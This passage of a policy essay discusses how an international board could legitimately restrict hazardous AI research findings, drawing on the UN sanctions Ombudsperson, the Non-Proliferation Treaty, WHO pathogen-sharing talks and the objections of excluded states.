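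Their own standard begins with the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect rights. For a review board, parliaments could renew their approval every three years at the draft treaty's review conference. They could judge the board's rules and published record without seeing its files. But they could not easily check whether that record is accurate, because originator control can keep files even from a country's own oversight committee.

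Buchanan and Keohane then judge the institution by three criteria. It should not persist in serious injustice, chiefly violations of the least disputed human rights, which include physical security. It should provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide. And its conduct should match its stated procedures and goals. They weigh these criteria together, so an institution that falls short on one may still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough.

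A board that left waterworks unwarned for months might fail the first criterion. A board that forbids the laboratory to warn anyone takes on the duty to warn. Its defenders could cite Buchanan and Keohane's warning against "duty dumping", which means assuming that an institution has a duty simply because it could help and nobody else is helping. But this board has the duty because it stopped the laboratory from helping.

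On the second criterion, the alternative to a board is voluntary disclosure. A laboratory can tell the manufacturer privately and publish once the patch is out, as security researchers often do. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave software makers early access without any treaty. A board improves on such voluntary arrangements only where they fail, for example when the manufacturer is in a rival country or the laboratory wants to publish at once. If most findings need neither an order to delay publication nor a go-between, a board that reviews all of them would be hard to justify.

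The third criterion is the most useful for catching favouritism. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that the International Monetary Fund applied its lending conditions more loosely in the 1990s to countries with powerful patrons. A board could be biased in the same way, restricting findings from some countries' laboratories for years while releasing similar ones from others within weeks. Totals by country of origin might prove this where no single case would, and a board could publish them once a year. If it handled only a few cases a year, it would have to combine several years, because annual totals might identify a finding.

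Finally, Buchanan and Keohane want outsiders to be able to check whether an institution meets the criteria and to argue over whom it answers to. They say officials must publicly justify their more controversial decisions and give critics a timely chance to respond. If an institution keeps withholding information outsiders need to judge it, they may presume it is illegitimate, just as a buyer may suspect a used car if the seller won't let a mechanic inspect it.

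### The argument from secrecy

This last requirement leads to a serious objection to any board of this kind. A board that binds others owes them its reasons, but fully explaining why a finding is dangerous would reveal the hazardous information. According to the objection, the board therefore cannot give those reasons and has no right to bind anyone.

Buchanan and Keohane defend a "very strong but rebuttable presumption of transparency". They argue that better public discussion can correct the harm done by too much openness, whereas the public has no democratic answer to secret action by unaccountable officials. That argument is plausible for trade negotiations, where openness may encourage delegates to posture, but it fails for the controller recipe, because no amount of discussion would take the recipe back from a criminal who had copied it. The presumption still applies to the board's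 votes, its criteria, the number of restrictions in force and the length of each one, because publishing these would not help anyone attack a waterworks.

The objection also assumes that the board owes complete reasons, to everyone, immediately. Each of those can be relaxed, at some cost.

A board could publish part of its reasons, as the UN does when it puts someone on its sanctions list for Al-Qaida and Islamic State. The Security Council has asked officials by resolution to publish a summary of the reasons as soon as they add a name, the Charity & Security Network notes. For the controllers, a notice might state that the board restricted a finding about industrial equipment by 28 votes to 7, because the method was easy to copy and a repair was six weeks away. Readers could criticise the criterion and check whether the restriction ended on time. They could not check whether the method was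 easy to copy, and a board that wanted to protect a member's spying could write the same notice. Partial reasons therefore help to hold a board to its rules, but they are weak evidence that it applied those rules honestly.

Delayed publication does more to encourage honesty. If the board must release the whole file once the patch is installed, members know while they vote that experts will eventually read their arguments. But the laboratory gets its explanation too late to change the decision, which falls short of the timely response that Buchanan and Keohane want. A member acting in bad faith may also have left office by then. Some findings never become safe to publish. A general method for removing safeguards, for example, could stay dangerous as long as people keep copies of old models.

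Expiry dates limit how much the board can do without giving reasons. A six-week restriction needs less justification than a permanent one, just as police may hold a suspect briefly on evidence that would never support a long sentence. American secrecy orders on patents expire, but agencies renew most of them. An AI board could require a fresh vote for each renewal, with a higher majority each time, and let the restriction lapse if the vote fails.

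The remaining option is for the board to give its full reasons immediately, but only to a few people who read the file on everyone else's behalf. This answers the objection most directly. Courts do something similar when a judge examines evidence that the public cannot see. The arrangement works only if the people kept out have reason to trust the readers, and they have little reason to trust readers whom the board picks, pays and can dismiss.

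The argument supports a narrower conclusion than the one drawn from it. It is strong against a permanent restriction that no outsider has reviewed and whose existence the board keeps secret. The controller case is different because the secrecy can end with the patch. If a finding stays dangerous indefinitely, the board's legitimacy would depend almost entirely on the independent reader.

### The Ombudsperson for the Al-Qaida sanctions list

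The UN has had an independent reader of this kind for over fifteen years. In 2001 a Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to Al-Qaida, and governments froze his assets. Nobody showed him the evidence. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the European regulation against him because he had been unable to defend himself. The court had no authority over the Security Council, but the list would be much less effective if European governments could not lawfully enforce it. In 2009 the Council created an independent Ombudsperson to review requests for removal, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson. The committee removed Kadi from the list in 2012.

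A person or company on the list can petition directly, without a lawyer, as the office's guide *For Future Petitioners* explains. The Ombudsperson asks governments for their evidence, usually travels to interview the petitioner, and sends the Council's committee a report with a recommendation. If he recommends keeping the name, it stays on the list. A name he recommends removing comes off after 60 days unless every member of the committee agrees to keep it or a member takes the case to the full Security Council. In recent cases the committee confirmed refusals on the day the Ombudsperson presented his report, while the two removals came 60 and 63 days after the report. A single government therefore cannot block a removal by objecting in the committee, and the committee is not known to have overruled a recommendation for removal.

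The UN Office of the Ombudsperson had accepted 112 petitions by March 2025, according to its *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). The office's 2018 figures (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2018) allow a comparison of earlier and later cases.

| Cases decided | Total | Removed | Kept | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to August 2018 | 74 | 57 | 17 | 77% |
| August 2018 to March 2025 | 31 | 15 | 16 | 48% |

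A reviewer who removes more than two-thirds of the names over fifteen years is clearly not a rubber stamp. Outsiders can't tell why the rate fell, because the reports are confidential. People with the strongest cases may have petitioned first, governments may have brought better evidence, or the office may have become stricter. The Ombudsperson has suggested publishing edited versions of the reports on people who came off the list, but he also noted that governments might hold back information if they expected it to be published.

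Until June 2024, petitioners received only a summary of the Ombudsperson's report. Now even those who lose receive the whole report, with only security-sensitive passages removed. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) calls access to the reasons a *sine qua non* of due process. The UN can therefore give the people most affected nearly complete reasons without making them public. An AI board could do the same for a laboratory whose finding it restricts, with almost no risk, since the laboratory wrote the finding. The board might still have to withhold passages that drew on another country's intelligence.

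The Ombudsperson depends on governments for secret evidence. His office has 22 standing agreements or arrangements for access to classified information, plus one for a single case, and he must respect any limits that the supplying government sets, which is another form of originator control. In the two cases that ended between late March and late September 2024, seven governments did not answer him. But he bases his analysis only on what he gathers during the review, so if the governments behind a listing don't answer the petitioner's account, he may find too little to justify keeping the name on the list. When Kadi's case came back in 2013, the EU court similarly ruled that if officials won't show the judges their secret evidence, the judges must decide on what has been disclosed. A government that wanted an AI finding restricted could face the same choice between showing the reviewer its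 grounds and losing the restriction.

The reviewer considers whether there is enough reason to keep someone on the list today, not whether the committee was right to add them. This test suits hazardous findings, because a restriction that was sensible in March may be pointless by June if the patch has been installed or a student has published the method. But the process is slow. Five cases that ended between July 2024 and March 2025 each took twelve to fourteen months after the office passed the petition to the committee. An AI board would need a reviewer who could rule in days, at least on whether a warning should go out.

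Someone whose bank account is frozen knows that something has happened to them, although the Ombudsperson worries that many people on the list have never heard of his office. But a government that runs the controllers may not know that a finding exists, so it cannot petition. A reviewer for an AI board would therefore need to open files without waiting for a complaint. If the board had wrongly restricted twenty findings, a reviewer who examined a random tenth of all restrictions would have about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of opening at least one of those files.

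### How independent the reviewer is

The office's weakest point is its dependence on the organisation it checks. The Ombudsperson works on a consultant's contract that depends on budget approval, and in 2024 he complained that he still lacked full autonomy over his staff. During the UN's cash crisis, he had to cancel an interview with a petitioner because there was no money for the trip, and held it two months late. Slow translations delayed other cases.

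Richard Malanjum, the Ombudsperson who wrote these reports, resigned in March 2025 with effect from October, without giving a reason in his report to the Council. His successor is Vera Ngassa, who has been a prosecutor and judge in Cameroon for over 36 years, according to The Sun's *Cameroonian born, Vera Ngassa appointed UNSC Ombudsperson*. The mandate is temporary and runs until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*. The Council must renew the office every three years, which gives an Ombudsperson who reviews the Council's work some reason to be careful, though the record of removals suggests that this has not made Ombudspersons timid.

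Disputes within the Council can also delay reform. Malanjum wanted to discuss publishing his reports with the committee's next chair, but in late March 2025 the Council had not appointed one. By August 2026, its members still had not agreed on who would lead any of its committees that year, mainly because of a dispute over the committee on Iran (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). An AI board's reviewer would be safer with a fixed single term, a budget set years ahead and the power to publish a yearly report without anyone's approval.

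Committee members also have unequal access to information. When a petitioner applies a second time, the permanent members can read the Ombudsperson's earlier reports on that person, but elected members may not have them. The Security Council's elected members were at a similar disadvantage with Iraq's declaration in 2002. The Ombudsperson asked for the old reports to be attached to the new one, which would take almost no effort. An AI board should attach earlier reports from the start, so that newly elected members can read what the founders already have in their archives.

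### A commission for leaks

The Ombudsperson hears complaints that a secret process treated someone unfairly. States that hand over secrets worry instead that the organisation will fail to protect them. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for a Confidentiality Commission to settle disputes over such breaches between a member state and the OPCW. The conference of all member states appoints the commission, so the director-general, whose staff may be at fault, doesn't choose its members.

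Before a dispute reaches the commission, the director-general investigates any alleged breach and can discipline staff or waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. Under the convention, the organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff. No dispute seems ever to have reached the commission. This might mean that the OPCW keeps secrets well, that governments which suspect a leak prefer to complain quietly, or that leaks are too hard to trace. The lack of cases is weak evidence for any of these explanations, but the commission costs little to maintain and may reassure chemical companies that let inspectors in.

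An AI board would probably need such a commission more than the OPCW does. A laboratory that submits its best work to a board with rival governments on it will ask what happens if the work turns up in a competitor's product. The treaty should allow compensation, as American law does for inventors under secrecy orders, because an apology would be worth little to the laboratory. The commission should be separate from whoever reviews restrictions. Every leak gives an organisation a reason to share less, and a single office responsible for both leaks and excessive restriction would tend to guard against whichever embarrassed it more.

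### Who should step aside

Recusal, the rule that an interested member takes no part, is meant to keep the vote itself fair, whereas an independent reviewer examines the decision afterwards. The rule is hard to apply on an international board. If every state with an interest in the controllers stood aside, a hundred states would be excluded, and the remaining members would be those with the least reason to care. So a recusal rule has to name particular interests, such as having the laboratory that made the finding or the company that must fix the flaw.

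Recusal can't work on a Council with only two members. Suppose an American laboratory finds the flaw and the United States steps aside. China would then decide alone what happens to American research, which Washington would never accept. If neither country steps aside, each judges its own laboratories. The only solution is to add members or to give such cases to someone else, such as a panel that both governments appoint in advance.

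On a larger board, the treaty must also specify how absences affect the number of votes needed. An expert panel of seven that requires a two-thirds majority needs five votes to act. If two members recuse themselves and the threshold stays at five, each remaining member has a veto. If the panel recalculates the threshold, four of the five are enough. A third option is to fill the empty places by lot from a reserve list, which keeps the panel at seven but shows the finding to more people.

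Members should not be the only judges of their own conflicts of interest. The independent reviewer could decide after hearing from the member. But members may challenge colleagues for tactical reasons, and a company could try to remove every expert who once worked for a competitor. The reviewer should therefore exclude someone only for a specific tie, such as shares in the company, a job there within the past two years, or a paper of their own that the ruling would help or hurt.

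Scientists from rival companies could give evidence without voting, as the bird flu researchers did in March 2012. The board could send scientists at two competing companies the same written questions, such as how many hours a skilled person would need to reproduce a reported attack, and have them answer separately. If a scientist who would benefit from publication and one who would benefit from delay give similar answers, the board can have some confidence in the figure. If their answers differ widely, the board knows which point its own staff should test. The companies might still share an interest, for example in playing down a weakness common to all their models, in which case agreement between them would prove little.

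Secret interests, such as a government's spying through the controller flaw, are harder to deal with. The board could require each member to declare privately to the reviewer whether any of its agencies already knew of the method, and could suspend a member's vote for some years if its declaration proved false. This would penalize only states whose lies were later exposed, but it would make lying riskier. Sending warnings by default would help more, because a member with a hidden interest would have much less to gain from its vote.

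The reviewer also needs protection from pressure. The Ombudsperson may not seek or receive instructions from any government, and he refuses to tell governments which way he is leaning before his report goes to the whole committee. In his 2024 report he said they should not try to "influence or coax" him, which suggests that some have tried. A reviewer for an AI board could adopt these rules and also publish a log of their private meetings with governments and companies, once the dates could no longer reveal a finding.

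Publishing recusals has the same problem. If South Korea's representative leaves the room when the board discusses industrial equipment, observers can guess where the laboratory is. The board could record recusals in the sealed file and release the names and reasons when the restriction ends.

### What leads people to accept decisions they cannot check

The rules discussed so far concern whether a board would deserve to be obeyed. Whether people would accept it is partly a separate question. Researchers have studied public acceptance with surveys and experiments, but for organisations far more open than a board that works in secret.

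The closest evidence on secrecy comes from *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), by Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues. They gave participants invented accounts of how representatives made decisions about schools, varying how open the process was. Openness could make participants more accepting of the procedure. But decision-makers who met behind closed doors and carefully justified the result afterwards were generally accepted about as well as those who met in public. Full openness did better only when the discussion came close to an ideal of reasoned deliberation.

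This is encouraging for a board because it suggests that people care more about getting an explanation than about watching the meeting. But a school board can explain itself completely, and nobody expects to be attacked because of its decisions. The experiment therefore gives more support to publishing full reasons later than to publishing partial reasons immediately. Invented school disputes are also very different from a foreign government's ruling on the safety of local water.

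Governments may overestimate how much the public trusts international organisations. *The Elite–Citizen Gap in International Organization Legitimacy* (2022), by Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and colleagues, compared surveys of citizens and elites (such as politicians, officials, business leaders and journalists) in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. Elites had more confidence than citizens in all six organisations studied, including the UN and the World Health Organization, and in four of the five countries. The people who negotiate an AI treaty will belong to the more trusting group. They could design a board that satisfies other diplomats but that voters see as a few powerful governments keeping secrets about the public's water supply.

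In remarks to the sanctions committee, the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2023) argued that fair procedures and independent review also help governments carry out sanctions effectively. The office has an obvious interest in this claim, but the Kadi case supports it, because a court stopped enforcing a measure that it considered unfair. A national court might likewise strike down an order requiring a laboratory to withhold a paper, especially in a country with strong protection for free speech.

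Before signing an agreement, a board's founders could have researchers test some of this by showing people in several countries different notices about the same imaginary restriction. One version would give only the decision, another would add the vote and the end date, another the dissenting members' objections, and another the signature of a reviewer from a rival country. The results might show which additions make people trust the board more. The test should also include a version in which the board is lying, because if people trust a dishonest board's notice as much as an honest one's, the notice doesn't protect them.

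## The objections of excluded states and the replies

Voters might accept a well-written notice even if their government rejects it. No review board for hazardous AI findings exists, so no state has objected to one, but governments have complained for decades about nuclear and health bodies that share dangerous knowledge or materials unequally. They object to having lower status, being exposed to danger, losing commercial advantage, contributing without getting anything in return, and being bound by rules they didn't agree to. Fixing one of these problems often does little to fix another, and some remedies would let many more people read the hazardous finding.

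### India's case against the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the NPT, a state that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 may keep its weapons, and every other member promises never to have any. The five that qualify (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) promise in return to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. India declined to sign in 1968, tested a device in 1974 and carried out five more tests in May 1998.

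Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended those tests a few months later in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998). He started from the premise that all nations have equally legitimate security interests. The five powers insist that nuclear weapons keep them safe. If that is true, Singh argued, the weapons would also keep India safe, so either everyone should disarm or everyone should have equal security. He thought nuclear weapons already protected most of the world, through NATO or an American guarantee, and that only Africa and southern Asia were left out. The treaty was originally limited to 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely and without conditions, which Singh thought made the inequality permanent.

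The usual reply is that limits on the spread of a weapon also protect states that don't have it. Thomas Graham led the American effort at the 1995 conference that extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Graham and Shaw (1998) traced the extension partly to the view that more nuclear-weapon states would harm international security. Pakistan's 1998 tests support this view, since they began 17 days after India started testing that year. An article in Himal Southasian argued that India had been safer just before its tests than a decade earlier, because its relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka had improved.

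But such a limit protects a state only from the countries it binds. Mexico has no nuclear-armed enemy next door. India had fought a war with China, which the treaty allows to keep its nuclear weapons, and Singh accused China of helping Pakistan to get them. The reply therefore works for most states but is rather weak for India.

Security was also only part of India's motive. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributed the tests to a consensus among Indian leaders and to "a widespread public thirst for international recognition". A large state without a seat could likewise complain that it lacked recognition, even if the board protected every country equally well. India also gained by holding out. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the states that control most nuclear exports, exempted it from the usual conditions, so it could buy reactors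 and fuel without joining the treaty. If the founders of an AI treaty made a similar exception, other states would learn to wait for one.

In the controller case, the three capable states resemble the five nuclear powers because they have an attack that others lack. A patch would take the attack away from all three within weeks, which is roughly the universal disarmament that Singh asked for. The objection is stronger against findings that nobody can patch and against founders' seats that never expire.

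One remedy is to let those seats lapse after, say, ten years unless two-thirds of all parties vote to renew them. Members of the NPT had similar leverage in 1995, when the treaty required them to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods, but they gave it up by extending it indefinitely. The remedy would not compromise secrecy, since the parties would vote on seats without reading any findings, but the United States and China would be reluctant to accept it.

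### Exposure without a warning

A government cannot disconnect its controllers if nobody tells it they are at risk. This objection assumes only that a state has a duty to protect its people and that the board is withholding something the state needs to protect them. It doesn't depend on any theory of equality.

The best support for the objection that secrecy leaves excluded states exposed comes from computer security. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm locked computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. It used a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency had reportedly kept for its own use, until someone stole the agency's attack code and published it. That secrecy left everyone exposed for years. But Microsoft had released a repair two months before the worm appeared, and many victims had not installed it, so the case also shows that a warning helps only those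 who can act on it.

Defenders of secrecy reply that attackers also learn from a warning where to look. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of an attack on a country's controllers before the patch is ready, and that a warning raises it to 10 per cent. The table gives the expected damage as a percentage of the damage an attack would do if every controller were connected.

| Share of controllers the country can disconnect | No warning | Warning | Effect |
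|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 2% | Safer |
| 50% | 5% | 5% | None |
| 10% | 5% | 9% | More exposed |

If a warning multiplies the chance of attack by *k*, a country gains only if it can disconnect more than 1 − 1/*k* of its controllers. Countries whose old pumps have no manual setting could not do this, so the board's warning to others would leave them worse off. Many of these countries would be poor.

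Some countries could not use a warning. That doesn't justify withholding it, since most countries could probably disconnect a good deal of equipment, but it means that a right to a warning is not enough. The board would also need to send engineers and spare parts to the countries that could not use the warning, preferably a few days before issuing it.

A right to defensive information could require the board to tell every state that uses the affected equipment which models are at risk and what to do. The board would have to do this within a fixed number of days, without waiting for a request, but would not share the method. Only the independent reviewer could allow a longer delay, and only until a stated date.

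To decide whom to warn, the board would need to know who runs which equipment. A central register of every country's pumps and valves would be very useful to an attacker, so many governments would refuse to contribute to it. Warning all member states may be simpler. National security agencies already publish routine advisories about flaws in industrial equipment, and the warning could go out as one of these, without mentioning AI or the board. Fewer attackers would notice it, but some operators would also treat it as routine.

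This right would answer the exposure objection without giving anyone a seat. A seat would mainly let a state check whether the board was honouring the right, and the reviewer could do that too.

### Secrecy that protects a commercial lead

The controller recipe has little commercial value, but other restricted findings could have a lot. A new training method that makes a model much better at finding flaws in software may also make it better at writing software, and a company that kept the method to itself could earn a great deal. If a board restricted publication for security reasons, it would also keep the method from the company's competitors. The board's member states might be the same two or three countries where the companies are based, and nobody else could check the board's reasons.

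China already makes this argument about American policy. It describes US export controls on advanced chips and model weights as attempts to maintain technological hegemony, according to China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. The American lead in the market gives the suspicion some basis. Third World Network, a group that campaigns on behalf of developing countries, cites an analysis by the think tank RAND in which American language models received about 93 per cent of visits to the main platforms in August 2025, against about 6 per cent for Chinese ones. These figures probably overstate the American lead because they leave out models that people download and run themselves, an area in which Chinese companies are strong.

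A restriction can protect both the public and a company's lead, so proof that an American laboratory gained from a restriction would not show that the board was wrong to impose it. Outsiders need some way to tell whether the board would have made the same decision if the laboratory had gained nothing.

The NPT negotiations provide the best precedent, because two nuclear powers responded to a reasonable fear. West Germany and Japan, among others, worried that international inspectors would burden their nuclear industries, and perhaps pick up trade secrets, while American and British competitors escaped inspection. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to the same inspectors, and Britain made a similar offer. The offers reassured competitors that the burden would be shared, though they did little to stop the spread of weapons, since both countries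 already had them and could keep their military plants closed.

A review board could copy the idea with a rule that nobody profits from a restricted finding. While the restriction lasted, the laboratory that found the method could not use it in its products, except to repair them. Laboratories would then have less commercial reason to seek secrecy. But they would also have less reason to report valuable methods, so the treaty might have to offer compensation.

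A seat on the board would change less than it seems to. A government with a seat could judge whether the stated danger was real, but it could also pass the method to any AI companies of its own. Two members with AI companies might trade favours, each voting to protect the other's laboratories. An outside reviewer with no company to help could check whether the laboratory was obeying the no-profit rule, and whether the board had restricted the whole paper when only one paragraph was dangerous. The reviewer would need access to the company's internal systems, which companies would resist, but only one more person would read the paper, rather than another government.

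### Indonesia's virus samples and the pandemic annex

Flu vaccines depend on countries sending virus samples to a WHO-coordinated network of laboratories. In early 2007 Indonesia, which then had more human deaths from H5N1 than any other country, stopped sending samples. It had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and it expected the vaccine to be too expensive for Indonesians. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, claimed sovereignty over viruses found in the country.

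Critics replied that Indonesia's refusal endangered everyone, including Indonesians, because laboratories could no longer see how the virus was changing. They were right about the danger, but Indonesia had been asked to contribute to a system that promised it nothing in return, and without the refusal there would have been little pressure to change that.

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. A manufacturer that wants virus samples from WHO's influenza network signs a contract and chooses from a list of commitments, such as giving WHO a tenth of the pandemic vaccine it makes. Companies that use the network also pay towards its running costs every year. The framework covers only influenza viruses that might cause a pandemic, so it would not apply to a new coronavirus.

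WHO's members tried to extend the bargain to other diseases in the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty they adopted on 20 May 2025, as WHO records. They postponed the hardest part, an annex on access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026).

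Under the treaty's main text, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20 per cent of their production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests in a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from a Canadian outlet hostile to the treaty, quotes the clause and notes that the annex must still define which manufacturers count as participating.

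The remaining dispute closely resembles Indonesia's. Developed countries want users to be able to obtain genetic sequences anonymously, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. But nobody can hold an anonymous user to a promise to supply vaccines. The African countries propose instead that samples and data stay with the country or region they come from. Before using them, a manufacturer would have to accept that country's access terms and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

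Some negotiators answer that companies can find the sequences elsewhere. Pakistan, speaking for its region, replied that having a sequence available somewhere is not the same as "timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access". Indonesia, now speaking for a group of countries from several regions, said that no country wants its response to the next pandemic "to depend on charity".

Even the scope of the annex is unsettled. At the eighth round of talks, in September 2026, delegates were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, and a note in the draft raised the possibility of excluding influenza (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). Presumably some delegates want to leave the 2011 influenza framework as it is.

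The ninth round ended on 13 November without an agreed text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reported that the chairs saw significant progress on access and benefits, and that three more rounds would follow in January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target, a year after the original deadline and two years after the treaty was adopted.

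An AI treaty would give Kenya less leverage than Indonesia had in 2007. In the flu case, Indonesia had the dangerous material and rich countries had the factories, so Indonesia could hold something back. In the controller case, both the recipe and the patch would probably come from rich countries. Kenya would contribute mostly by giving up freedoms, such as building large AI systems or publishing restricted research, and by reporting attacks on its waterworks. National data could be another contribution. South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, complains in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that these countries risk depending on foreign AI trained on their own data.

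To share benefits fairly, an AI treaty might give every country free patches on the same day, paid engineers to install them, and tests of public infrastructure by the most capable models. In the 2026 access dispute, allies complained about the lack of such tests, and poorer countries had even less access. Patches and engineers reveal nothing about how an attack works. If the board ran the tests on its own computers, a country could learn about flaws in its systems without receiving the model.

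The slow pace of the annex is a reason to settle these terms in the founding treaty. But if WHO's members had insisted on that, they might not have reached a Pandemic Agreement at all. A compromise would be to guarantee a small benefit in the treaty and negotiate the rest afterwards. The benefit would probably be free patches, which most states would find hard to oppose.

### Rules that a state never agreed to

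Singh also objected to the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, which could enter into force only once 44 named states had ratified it. India was one of the 44, although it had said during the negotiations that it could not join. Singh thought this broke the rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that a treaty cannot impose obligations on a state that has not accepted it.

His legal argument is doubtful. The clause put diplomatic pressure on India but didn't oblige it to do anything, and it let India hold up the ban for everyone else. India has not signed, and the treaty is still not in force. A treaty that can't take effect until certain named states ratify it gives each of them a veto, whether or not they want to take part.

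The general objection is stronger. A state outside an AI treaty would be affected by the board's decisions about its own waterworks, and it might face pressure to obey them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes an agreement among NATO members and China and expects them to push other states to sign, because AI development endangers everyone. In 1956, governments outside the drafting group could at least comment on the IAEA's rules before they were adopted.

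One fair reply is that publication also imposes risks without consent. If a laboratory in a non-member state published the controller recipe, it would endanger waterworks in a hundred countries without asking any of them. This is a good reason for some rule that binds everyone, but not for having two governments write it.

Expertise doesn't fully answer the objection either. Finke considers letting a council of experts decide when to relax limits on AI, but notes that governments might weigh the dangers differently, for example by giving more importance to unemployment. They would see the council's rulings as a loss of sovereignty and be less likely to join. A review board of scientists would face a milder form of this problem, since each ruling would concern a single paper.

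A member that no longer consents could leave. Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest large data centre so far took about that long to build, and members should have time to respond if an outsider starts to catch up. That is shorter than the notice in most of the 86 agreements in one study he cites, and much shorter than the twelve months in the draft AI treaty. The length also matters for a review board because a departing state would keep reading findings until it left. The treaty could end the state's access to new findings on the day it gave notice, and require it to keep earlier ones secret after it left.

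That promise might not hold. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and Finke notes that the United Nations doesn't recognise the withdrawal. North Korea tested nuclear weapons despite the dispute over its status.

Leaving is also a poor remedy for most excluded states. Kenya would regain the freedom to publish such research, but it doesn't produce any. It would also lose its place on the list of states that receive warnings, and it would still have the controllers.

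### The UN debates and the new organisation in Shanghai

Developing countries have mostly asked the UN for a different kind of inclusion. When the General Assembly launched its Global Dialogue on AI governance in September 2025, the Group of 77 (2025), a coalition of developing countries that negotiates alongside China, called for training, affordable finance, technology transfer and fair access to data. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first full meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

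The Group of 77 (2026) argued there that AI governance would fail if the most technologically advanced countries designed it alone. It called the UN the most legitimate forum and wanted member states to stay at the centre. Neither statement mentions dangerous research results or who should read them. They are good evidence that these countries would object to a council of two, but weak evidence that they want to see restricted findings. The group describes AI as "first and foremost, a development issue", so its members might care more about benefits than about votes on secrecy.

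The coalition's partnership with China makes its position awkward, because China would hold half the seats on the draft treaty's Executive Council while the countries it speaks alongside would have none.

China has also started its own organisation. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization along with a thirteen-point plan for AI governance (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Brazil, Cameroon, Ethiopia and Venezuela also joined. No Western country is a founder, and India's World expects none to join.

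Ten days before the signing, China's ambassador in Geneva urged governments to uphold the UN as the main channel, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). The new organisation is outside the UN system, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony and told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

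So far the organisation offers training and cooperation. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that President Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years. The organisation's published aims include making AI safe and fair, but no reported term of the agreement gives it power over research papers. It is therefore not a rival review board, though it could become one more easily than a group of states that had never met.

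Two boards could unknowingly undo each other's restrictions. If one restricted the controller recipe and a laboratory under the other found the same flaw, the second board could publish it. To prevent this, each would have to tell the other that it held a finding about industrial equipment, which would reveal part of the secret to the states it had excluded. China could link the two boards if it belonged to both, but the other members would then rely on China for warnings much as American allies rely on Washington.

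Besides the Shanghai organisation, states can turn to the Digital Cooperation Organization, which five countries founded in 2020 and which expects to grow from 16 members to 24. Its secretary-general, Deemah Al-Yahya, says countries join because "rules written without you are rules you inherit", according to Arab News' *Digital Cooperation Organization confirms 8 candidate countries in historic membership expansion*. The candidates include Kenya and Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan, which took three decades to find an IAEA area group that would admit it, is also a founder of the Shanghai organisation.

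The camps are less separate than their membership lists suggest. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), an opinion piece, presents a September statement by G20 innovation ministers as the beginning of an American answer to Shanghai, but China was among the countries that agreed to the statement.

### What each remedy would cost in secrecy

| Remedy | Objection it answers best | What it leaves open | Cost in secrecy |
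|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating seats | Unequal status | Exposure of states still waiting for a turn | High if new members read old files |
| Regional representatives | Lack of consent | Rivalries within a region | One more government reading per region |
| Benefit sharing | Contribution without return | Any say in decisions | None for patches and money |
| Right to ask for reconsideration | Commercial advantage | States that received no notice | Low, unless states use requests to fish for details |
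| Right to defensive information | Exposure | Unequal status | A warning may show attackers where to look |

Rotating seats are the remedy that adds the most risk of a leak, because each rotation lets more governments see the findings. A board with two permanent members and ten others that change every two years would seat 52 governments over ten years. If each had a 2 per cent chance of leaking a finding that stayed dangerous throughout, the chance of a leak would be about 65 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵²), against 22 per cent for twelve permanent members. The board could show new members only the findings that arrived during their term. But then the permanent members would know the history of older restrictions, while newcomers would have to vote on renewing them without that knowledge.

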